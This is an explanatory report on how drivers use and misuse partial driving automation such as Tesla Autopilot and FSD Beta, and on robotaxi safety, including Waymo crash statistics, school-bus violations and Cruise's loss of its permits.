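$$\text{uncorrected failures per mile} = \text{failures per mile} \times \text{share that the driver misses}$$

Suppose an early version of the software fails critically every 200 miles and an alert driver misses one failure in 100, so one failure goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. A later version fails every 2,000 miles, but its driver is more relaxed. If that driver misses one failure in 20, one goes uncorrected every 40,000 miles and the car is safer than before. If the driver misses one in five, one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles and the car is more dangerous than before, even though the software is better. The journalist's experience is evidence that drivers miss more failures as the software improves, but one person's account is not enough to tell whether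 the extra misses outweigh the drop in failures.

### Phones, food and hands off the wheel

Drivers turn to other activities when automation leaves them little to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab have studied this by lending people instrumented cars and filming them for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers 10 drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures include IIHS's corrections for errors in how researchers had coded the video. The seventeenfold increase does not show how common hands-off driving became, because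 it could be a rise from 0.1% to 1.7% of the time or from 1% to 17%.

A later study of the same model, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), gives a better idea of how often drivers are distracted. In it, 29 volunteers each drove for four weeks, in three groups that had different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often on highways with Pilot Assist on than with it off. In two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group, whose members did a lot of highway driving, stayed about level, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

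Part of the difference between assisted and unassisted driving may come from when people switch the system on. One of the Tesla users looked away for a couple of minutes at a time, but only on straight roads with a long view ahead, where such a driver might have picked up a phone anyway. Another, who took their attention off the road for 15 to 20 seconds to reply to emails, used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving a Honda Civic. Comparing assisted and unassisted driving only on highways, as IIHS did, removes some of this effect but not all, because highways also vary. The effect would not easily explain why the same people became more distracted within a month.

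Glances that long are alarming by ordinary standards. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). That figure may not hold when a car keeps its own lane and distance. But at 70 miles per hour a car covers about 470 metres in 15 seconds, and a driver looking away for that long would not see a hazard that the system missed.

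Not all on-road research finds such lapses. Nordhoff and colleagues cite glance studies by Morando, Solís-Marcos and others in which users of partial automation took their eyes off the road. They also cite a study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

Even occasional inattention adds up across a fleet. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. Ford counts a billion hands-free miles driven with it, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. If drivers looked elsewhere for 5% of that distance, nobody was supervising the car for 50 million miles. US investigators have concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes,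 insurance claims* (2026).

### Losing track of the mode

Mode confusion occurs when a driver thinks the car is in one mode but it is in another. For example, a driver might nudge the wheel on a bend, which switches off lane centring but leaves cruise control on. The car holds its speed and seems to be driving itself, but it is no longer steering. The driver may not notice until the car drifts out of the lane.

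Tesla's attention check could cause this kind of surprise. At the time of the interviews, drivers showed they were paying attention by applying a slight turning force to the wheel, but too much force switched the system off. One user called this a safety issue because the change could shock a driver who was only trying to prove they were attentive. Another found it hard to use two hands without cancelling the automation, so a driver who held the wheel firmly was more likely to end up in a mode they hadn't chosen.

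Most of the drivers interviewed also had two systems in the same car, which placed different demands on them. A driver who relaxes under Autopilot on the highway has to become much more alert when FSD Beta takes over the steering in town. Nordhoff and colleagues recommend research into whether switching between the two affects drivers' ability to monitor and intervene.

### Roads the system was not designed for

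Of the 103 people interviewed, 48 talked about using Autopilot outside its operating conditions, such as on city streets, at roundabouts and on unmarked roads. Some had not known it was meant for highways. Others were curious about its limits, or had found that it seemed to work well enough elsewhere. One driver used a laptop while the car drove along an empty country road at about 45 miles per hour. The driver didn't notice when the car entered a small town where the limit was 25 miles per hour lower, and the police stopped them at once.

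A short drive with an instructor may teach drivers some of what the car can and cannot do. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018), 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car drove two different models. They drove for about 20 minutes on a route that included a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, while an expert beside them explained the functions. Before and after the drive, they rated how far they trusted such a car in 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in the car to keep its lane and distance in ordinary highway traffic, which the cars could do, rose from 4.21 to 4.62. Trust in it to handle highway curves, where the cars sometimes strayed out of the lane, fell from 3.63 to 2.81.

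These changes are consistent with better resolution. Trust also fell for rain, night driving and a deer crossing the road, none of which participants had encountered. Lower trust was an improvement in the case of the deer, because none of the cars could detect animals, but the lower ratings may partly reflect the expert's explanations or a general loss of confidence.

Drivers may know a system's limits and still not respect them. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, analysed the same Tesla interviews and found that most participants understood that both systems needed constant supervision, but many of them still misused Autopilot. Drivers who misuse a system on the wrong kind of road can also become more likely to do so again, because each trip without trouble makes the road seem suitable.

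### Speed, tiredness and longer trips

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people drive because a system is there, and it can reduce the system's benefit. For example, a driver might set a higher speed because the car keeps its own distance. The interviews contain more evidence of the opposite. Fifteen people said that Autopilot had made them less aggressive, and several of them mentioned speeding less. One, who had had speeding tickets and reckless driving charges, reported no longer caring what other drivers did. These are self-reports from people who like the product, but the effect is plausible because someone who isn't controlling the speed has less reason to compete for position.

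Using Autopilot while tired is more worrying, because a person who would otherwise have stopped for the night may keep going if the car seems able to cope with a lapse. Twenty-two people described relying on Autopilot in situations such as bad weather, tiredness or distraction, and one said it came in handy after "a few too many drinks". One driver reported arriving wide awake after 18 to 20 hours on the road. Another briefly nodded off after 17 or 18 hours and decided it was time to remove the weight used to bypass the steering-wheel sensor. Feeling rested is a poor guide to being alert. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a study by Ahlström and colleagues in which partial automation had little effect on fatigue by day but increased sleepiness at night.

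Forty-four people linked Autopilot to long road trips. If a system cut an owner's crash risk per mile by 10% but led them to drive 20% farther, their total risk would rise by 8% ($0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$). Findings conflict on whether automation makes people drive more overall, and some of these trips may have replaced flights or trips in another car.

### Fading skill

Pilots and drivers who rarely steer by hand get less practice at it. Nineteen of the Tesla users described losing skill or feeling uncomfortable when driving manually. One borrowed a friend's ordinary car for a road trip and found driving it so frightening that they felt unable to look away from the road.

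That driver was at least watching the road. The discomfort may come from a loss of confidence or from unfamiliarity with the car, and interviews cannot distinguish these from a real loss of skill. A better test would measure people's steering and braking before they buy such a car and again a year later, and compare the results with those of buyers of cars without the system. If skill fades, the loss would matter most during a takeover, when a driver may have to brake and steer on a wet bend with a second's notice.

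### Why unfinished software kept some drivers alert

The same people described behaving very differently with Autopilot and with FSD Beta. The table shows how many mentioned each effect. All 103 had Autopilot, and 82% also had FSD Beta.

| Effect mentioned | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | None recorded |
| More mental or physical work | None recorded | 25 |
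| Eyes off the road | 46 | None recorded |
| One hand on the wheel | 63 | 31 |
| No hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering or falling asleep | 15 | None recorded |

The counts are not rates of misuse, because some people were describing a risk rather than their own habits, and others may have had lapses they did not mention. But the contrast is large, and the drivers gave a clear reason for it. One had taken over from FSD Beta 43 times on an 11-mile round trip to work. Another estimated giving Autopilot 80% of their normal attention and FSD Beta 200%. Users compared supervising FSD Beta to babysitting or teaching a teenager to drive.

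Their trust followed the same pattern. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker report that 93% trusted Autopilot and 42% trusted FSD Beta. Most of these drivers, then, responded to the less predictable system with lower trust and closer monitoring, as drivers with calibrated trust should.

Unpredictable software is not necessarily safer. Constant supervision was tiring, and some drivers switched the system off or took breaks from it, which removes any benefit. Drivers who are ready for a common failure can also be unprepared for a rare one. Several kept their right foot over the accelerator because FSD Beta so often braked unnecessarily, and they would have taken longer to reach the brake if the car had failed to stop.

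The alertness may not have lasted either. Participants had used Autopilot for an average of about 27 months and FSD Beta for about eight, and they used them on different roads, so the difference between the two systems may partly reflect experience and traffic. Tesla had also selected FSD Beta testers partly for their high safety scores, and some treated supervising the system as a job. Even in this group, one person admitted nodding off on an empty highway while "using FSD", although the study's count attributes all such cases to Autopilot. The Electrek journalist stayed attentive through ten years of frequent corrections, but his attention began to slip once corrections became rare. His account suggests that frequent failures had kept him alert, and that knowing the system's limits was not enough on its own.

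### Names, warnings and advertising

A buyer who hears "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving" could reasonably expect more than a Level 2 system offers. Some of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviewees said the names had misled them at first. Of all participants, 17% thought Autopilot made driving autonomous, and 75% agreed that it had no safety issues. The participants were mostly enthusiasts, and 30% were engineers, so ordinary buyers may be more easily misled.

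But false belief explains only part of the misuse. Since 79% knew that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous, at least 24 of the 46 who mentioned taking their eyes off the road must have known it. Renaming the system would do little for people who already understand it. A new name might help the beginner who first drove with no hands on the wheel because nobody had explained the system, but a lesson at the dealership would also help.

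Tesla has also given drivers conflicting messages. It warned FSD Beta testers by email that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent. Participants said the warning made them more watchful. Electrek collected more recent posts in which the company called the system "your personal chauffeur" and promoted it through a 71-year-old buyer with failing eyesight. Asked whether the system allowed texting while driving, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla's terms still require full supervision. Electrek selected these posts to support its criticism, and they are not evidence of how many people believed the company's claims.

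One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of how a system is described. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues analysed video of 25 people in a simulator that behaved the same for everyone. The researchers told some participants to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, as at Level 2, and told the others that the system would handle everything but might ask them to take over, as at Level 3. In eight near-miss scenarios, the Level 2 group kept their hands higher on the wheel, which the researchers interpret as lower trust. What people are told about a system can therefore change how they use it, even when the driving is identical. However, a brand name is likely to have a weaker effect than these explicit instructions. Researchers could measure the effect of a name directly by randomly giving the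 same system different names.

### Attention reminders and the ways around them

Manufacturers try to prevent misuse by monitoring drivers, warning them and, if they do not respond, withdrawing the system. IIHS and the AgeLab studied how 14 people with no experience of partial automation responded to such warnings during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. If Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor detected no hands, the car displayed an icon, a flashing light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver ignored these, the alerts became louder and more insistent. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed to a stop, and the driver could not use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

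The 14 drivers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%.

Video showed that as the month went on, drivers more often looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel around the alerts. They also let go of the wheel again sooner once an alert stopped. They had learned how long they could wait and how small a movement was enough for the sensor. An engineer who saw only the escalations might conclude that they had become more attentive. IIHS says that several short lapses may be safer than one long one, but that if lapses become frequent enough, the moments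 of attention between them do little good.

The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. About half the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough, so attentive drivers received repeated false alarms. One driver in Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews had nodded off with their hands on the wheel, and the car gave no warning. Others deliberately fooled the sensor with a clip-on weight, a tungsten bar or rolls of pennies. Better instruction would not stop someone who has bought a device to fool the sensor.

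Cameras that track the driver's gaze are harder to fool. One person wrote an entire email while driving a Model X without such monitoring, but said they couldn't do so in a Model 3 because its cabin camera monitored them. But a camera can only confirm where the eyes are pointing, so the driver who failed to recognise their own exit might have passed its check. In March 2024, IIHS's first ratings of these safeguards gave low marks to Tesla and several rivals, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated only "marginal".

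Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, concludes that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, and that manufacturers now need to design them to reward attention. Lockouts give drivers a reason to comply, but a steering-wheel sensor lets them comply by nudging the wheel.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Distraction might be acceptable if partial automation prevented more crashes than it caused. To find out, researchers have to separate its effects from those of automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have. Emergency braking intervenes only when a collision is close and leaves the driver's work unchanged, while partial automation takes over routine work and changes what the driver does for the whole trip.

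The evidence for emergency braking is much better. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, as Automotive Fleet reports. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring, did not reduce claims further. In a previous bulletin, HLDI had interpreted early evidence as a sign that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but later work did not support this.

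Claims data alone could easily fail to show a real benefit. According to Automotive Dive, HLDI could not separate highway crashes from those on residential streets, where drivers would rarely have used the system. If drivers used it in situations that accounted for 10% of their claims, and it prevented a fifth of those, total claims would fall by only 2%.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined crash rates for Nissan Rogues and for BMWs from 2013 to 2017, using police reports to distinguish between types of road. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane departure prevention alone. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on limited-access highways, but also on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or below, where the system would seldom have been on. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains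 at least part of the difference. For example, buyers who pay for the extra equipment may drive more carefully or live in safer places.

When IIHS announced these results, its president, David Harkey, called partial automation a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats (IIHS, 2024). By July 2026 he was more positive. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), he says that the systems can have a safety benefit but worries that they will encourage distraction. The article gives no new crash figures to support his change of view. The studies of Nissans and BMWs covered systems that are now old, and newer ones may do better or may make drivers less attentive.

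HLDI found that Mazdas with several crash-avoidance features had up to 39% fewer insurance claims, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the simplest bundle had only emergency braking, while the most advanced also had pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warnings. The larger benefit of the most advanced bundle could have come from any of these additions.

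An insurance discount is even weaker evidence of safety. The insurer Lemonade says it will charge about half as much per mile when Full Self-Driving is on, according to Digital Insurance's *Auto insurance shopping growth slows to 3%*. The lower price may reflect easier roads, careful customers or a wish to attract Tesla owners.

Police reports also cannot show how often distraction cancels out the benefit. IIHS compared them with data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but the police had recorded phone use in under 1%. Researchers therefore need recordings from inside the car as well as crash reports to find out whether assisted drivers crash because they are distracted.

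### What behaviour reveals about trust

A driver who takes both hands off the wheel does not necessarily trust the car, since hand position may instead reflect the rules or the equipment. Petkac and colleagues told only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, so that group's higher hand positions may show obedience rather than distrust. In the Tesla interviews, people held the wheel with one hand partly because that produced the right force for the sensor. One driver took both hands off before looking away to avoid steering by accident, which is closer to a precaution than to confidence in the car.

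Looking away is a better sign of reliance, although some drivers use their phones at the wheel even without automation. Volunteers in the studies of borrowed cars knew they were on camera, which probably made them more careful than usual. But because the car was new to them, they may also have experimented in ways that an owner would soon tire of. With 10, 14 or 29 drivers, a few unusual people can also shape the result, as the driver with 12 lockouts did.

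A stronger study would follow owners for a year and make the system available on randomly chosen days, so that drivers could not reserve it for easy roads. Before each trip, it would also ask them which stretches they expected the car to handle without help. If a driver expected trouble at a junction and still picked up a phone there, that would not be overtrust in the car.

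## Robotaxis in city traffic

A robotaxi has no supervising driver, so passengers, pedestrians and voters have to judge the car and the company behind it. Crash statistics mostly favour the cars, but videos show individual cars doing things that no careful driver would do, such as passing a school bus as children get off. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about how often the cars crash, but a video can sometimes reveal that every car in a fleet breaks the same traffic rule, which a crash rate cannot show.

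### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, most recently Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Peer reviewers have not checked the newer figures, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

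The main independent comparison is IIHS's *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), which counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
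|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 against 3.77 per million miles (82% lower) |
| Same | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | About 3 against 58 expected (95% lower) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 1.28 against 4.06 per million miles (68% lower) |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% lower |

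Waymo's injury figure depends partly on an assumption about crashes that are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about $3.77 \times 0.68 = 2.56$ per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

The independent IIHS analysis relies on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that Waymo publishes. Collision Repair Mag reports that no other company had published enough mileage for a direct comparison, so Waymo's record is not evidence about its competitors. Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined reports from all operators and found 512 crashes in which the company had named a police agency on the form. In at least 237 of them, the written description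 did not mention the police.

A researcher who relies on such descriptions could miss crashes that belong in the count. But even if Teoh and colleagues missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said it was fair to say that the cars crash less than humans where they operate, and the evidence supports that.

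The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result by roughly half. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. If the police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's figure for injury crashes in San Francisco, a 90% reduction, fits this explanation but covers different years.

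Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's robotaxis 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Drivers who cannot foresee when a robotaxi will brake should run into the back of it more often, so unexpected braking does not seem to have made this kind of crash more common than it is for human drivers, though it may still cause some. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, a much larger difference.

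### Empty cars and average drivers

A robotaxi travelling between passengers has no occupants who could be injured. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang compared for severity, against 66% of human-driver crashes. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That figure is for injuries per crash and may not apply to Waymo's lower injury rate per mile. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also less frequent, by 82%.

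Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a stricter comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired and distracted drivers account for 5% of miles and 30% of crashes. The remaining drivers would then crash at $0.70/0.95$, or about 74%, of the average rate. A robotaxi with a crash rate 68% below average would be about 57% below the rate for those remaining drivers. Waymo says nobody publishes the data needed to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers in this way.

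Waymo also does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable result, as expected from the RAND calculation. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

### The child in Santa Monica

Judgments of a robotaxi's driving can depend heavily on the question asked, as in the Santa Monica collision of January 2026. Waymo claimed that an attentive human would have hit the child harder, but the claim comes from a model that starts with the car already travelling at 17 miles per hour, so it cannot show whether that speed was sensible.

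*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot penalise companies. It describes a crash in which a car with an automated driving system hit a 9-year-old girl. She had got out of a car in a queue of five and run across the road in front of it. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 miles per hour.

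*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that federal regulators had earlier described her as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference matters because a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is a warning that children may be getting out. A careful human driver might have slowed further, or might have driven past at 25 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, which is a better question than how quickly this car braked. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account.

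### Robotaxis and school buses

Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which Waymo cars passed buses with their stop arms out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A local television station broadcast a video of one case in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district documented 19 more cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin cases, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

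*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the reason Waymo gave for the violations in its recall documents. Waymo's engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car could stop correctly for a bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. The rules to stop for a school bus and to avoid holding it up each make sense separately, but here they conflicted. No outsider could have inferred this conflict from the videos, and someone watching them might conclude that the cars had not detected the buses.

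Outsiders also could not check whether the explanation was complete. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025, but Atlanta's count of incidents goes back to May. Either the earlier incidents had another cause, or older software had a similar fault that the recall did not cover.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed the recall in December, but the violations continued after the update. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the company had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were boarding and leaving buses, and said the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service when it knows its cars are breaking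 a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hit, that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that they did better than human drivers. It also congratulated the district on reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. Waymo's cars may do better, but these numbers are not enough to show it. If they met 200 stopped buses a week in Austin, 20 violations over 15 weeks would be one in every 150 encounters. If they met 2,000 a week, it would be one in 1,500. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters in Austin for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and the statement included neither.

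A robotaxi's traffic violation may be a sign of a fault in every car running the same software, whereas one human driver illegally passing a bus is little evidence of how the next driver will behave. Because the cars share software, a successful update can correct the whole fleet within days, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, four of them before the Waymo moved off (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

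The car had stopped correctly and moved only after a worker gave it the wrong answer, though to a bystander this would have looked like another software failure. The software was still partly responsible, since it accepted an answer that contradicted its camera images. The preliminary report does not explain why the worker said no. The picture may have been poor, the worker may have been hurried, or the company may have trained the worker badly, and each problem would need a different remedy.

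Audacy reports that the NTSB is examining another incident, which occurred on 25 March, and cases in Austin of vehicles passing lowered railway-crossing arms.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

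Any violation after the update shows that it did not fully solve the problem, but the fact that most violations came after it does not show that it was useless. If NHTSA's count covered three school months before the update and six after it, an update that cut monthly violations by a third would still leave 57% of them in the later period. Growth in the fleet would raise that share further. Waymo's reply is also incomplete, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation and the months since March include the summer holidays. Neither side's statement gives the violation rate per encounter before and after the update, which would settle the matter.

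### What remote assistance adds

Remote assistants give a car information or advice, but the car still chooses its own path. They also respond to incidents. After an incident in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo says that an independent audit found its programme consistent with the industry's best practices, and that remote assistance has helped it expand safely. If so, the crash record reflects the software and the staff together. A passenger can reasonably rely on that record while the arrangement stays the same. The record would be weaker evidence if the company halved the staff per car or gave them harder questions to handle, and the public might not hear of either change.

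To judge the risk, outsiders need to know how often the cars ask for help and how often the answer is wrong, but they don't have either rate. A calculation with made-up rates shows how much the result can vary. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. If a car asked one question every 500 miles and remote staff answered one in 1,000 wrongly, there would be four wrong answers a week. If it asked every 50 miles, there would be 40. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

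Passengers may also trust robotaxis too little if companies don't tell them about remote staff. A passenger who learns about these staff from a news story may conclude that someone in another state has been driving the car. Regularly publishing the number and type of requests for remote help would correct that mistake and show whether the software needs less help over time.

### How Cruise lost its permits

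On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging, the most damaging part of the incident, out of its account.

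Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

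California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Blad, the state had determined that the cars could not operate safely without a human driver, and it accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had given NHTSA a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was small compared with the loss of the robotaxi business, which General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

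This is good evidence that a company can lose regulators' trust by not being candid, because the regulators gave that as a reason for acting. It is weaker evidence about the public's trust. People learned about the dragging, which was horrifying in itself, at about the same time as they learned that Cruise had not fully disclosed it, so one cannot separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by describing the same crash to everyone and varying only whether the company reported it promptly and in full.

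The case also affects how far the public can trust other companies' reports. Cruise's omission became known because there was a recording and an injured person. Minor incidents often have no outside witness, so the public depends on the company's own account of them.

### Blocked streets and emergency crews

A robotaxi can cause harm without hitting anything, for example by stopping across a junction and delaying an ambulance. NHTSA requires companies to report collisions, but The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data.

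By early August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work. Both Cruise and Waymo were operating in the city at the time. Firefighters busy with an emergency probably did not record every case, so the true number may have been higher. Human drivers also block fire engines, but there is no equivalent count for them. However, firefighters can wave or shout at a human driver to move, while robotaxis have not always responded to such instructions.

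Robotaxis can also stall in clusters. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but had sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. Human drivers decide for themselves when to cross a dark junction, so one driver's hesitation does not slow down drivers across the city. An average rate of stalling would not reveal this weakness, because it does not show how many cars stall at the same time.

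News reports are a poor substitute for proper incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined a database of reported AI incidents with mileage data and calculated 1.67 incidents per million automated miles. It warns against comparing this rate with human crash rates, because the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the mileage covers only California.

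The cases journalists choose are also atypical. When a Waymo car hit a small dog in San Francisco, a passenger posted about it online. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, such incidents led to protests, and a city supervisor, Jackie Fielder, called for residents to get a vote on whether the cars may operate in their communities. Human drivers kill many animals without causing protests. Still, residents may reasonably want a say in a service a company has brought to their streets, even if it causes fewer injuries than the traffic it replaces.

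### Taking advantage of a car that yields

Pedestrians who expect a robotaxi to stop can cross in front of it. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed this in 2018 as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians normally wait because a human driver may be distracted or aggressive, but they have little reason to wait if the car is certain to stop.

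Let $B$ be the benefit of crossing at once, $H$ the harm of being hit and $q$ the chance that the car fails to stop. On this reasoning a pedestrian steps out when

$$B > qH$$

Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting for a gap. They will step out only if they think the chance of being hit is below 1 in 100,000. If they put that chance at 1 in 10,000 for a human driver and 1 in a million for a robotaxi, they will wait for the human driver but step out in front of the robotaxi. Their estimate may be right, so they do not necessarily overtrust the robotaxi. When the robotaxi brakes hard, its passengers and the drivers behind bear the consequences.

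Crossing becomes dangerous when the estimate is wrong or out of date. No software can stop a car in less than its minimum braking distance. A company may also respond to this behaviour by making its cars more assertive, and pedestrians used to the older software would have no way of knowing. They might also mistake an ordinary car of the same model for a robotaxi. Batur and Pendyala found in their survey that riders were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles, which is a reason to take this danger seriously, although the finding concerns what people say they would do.

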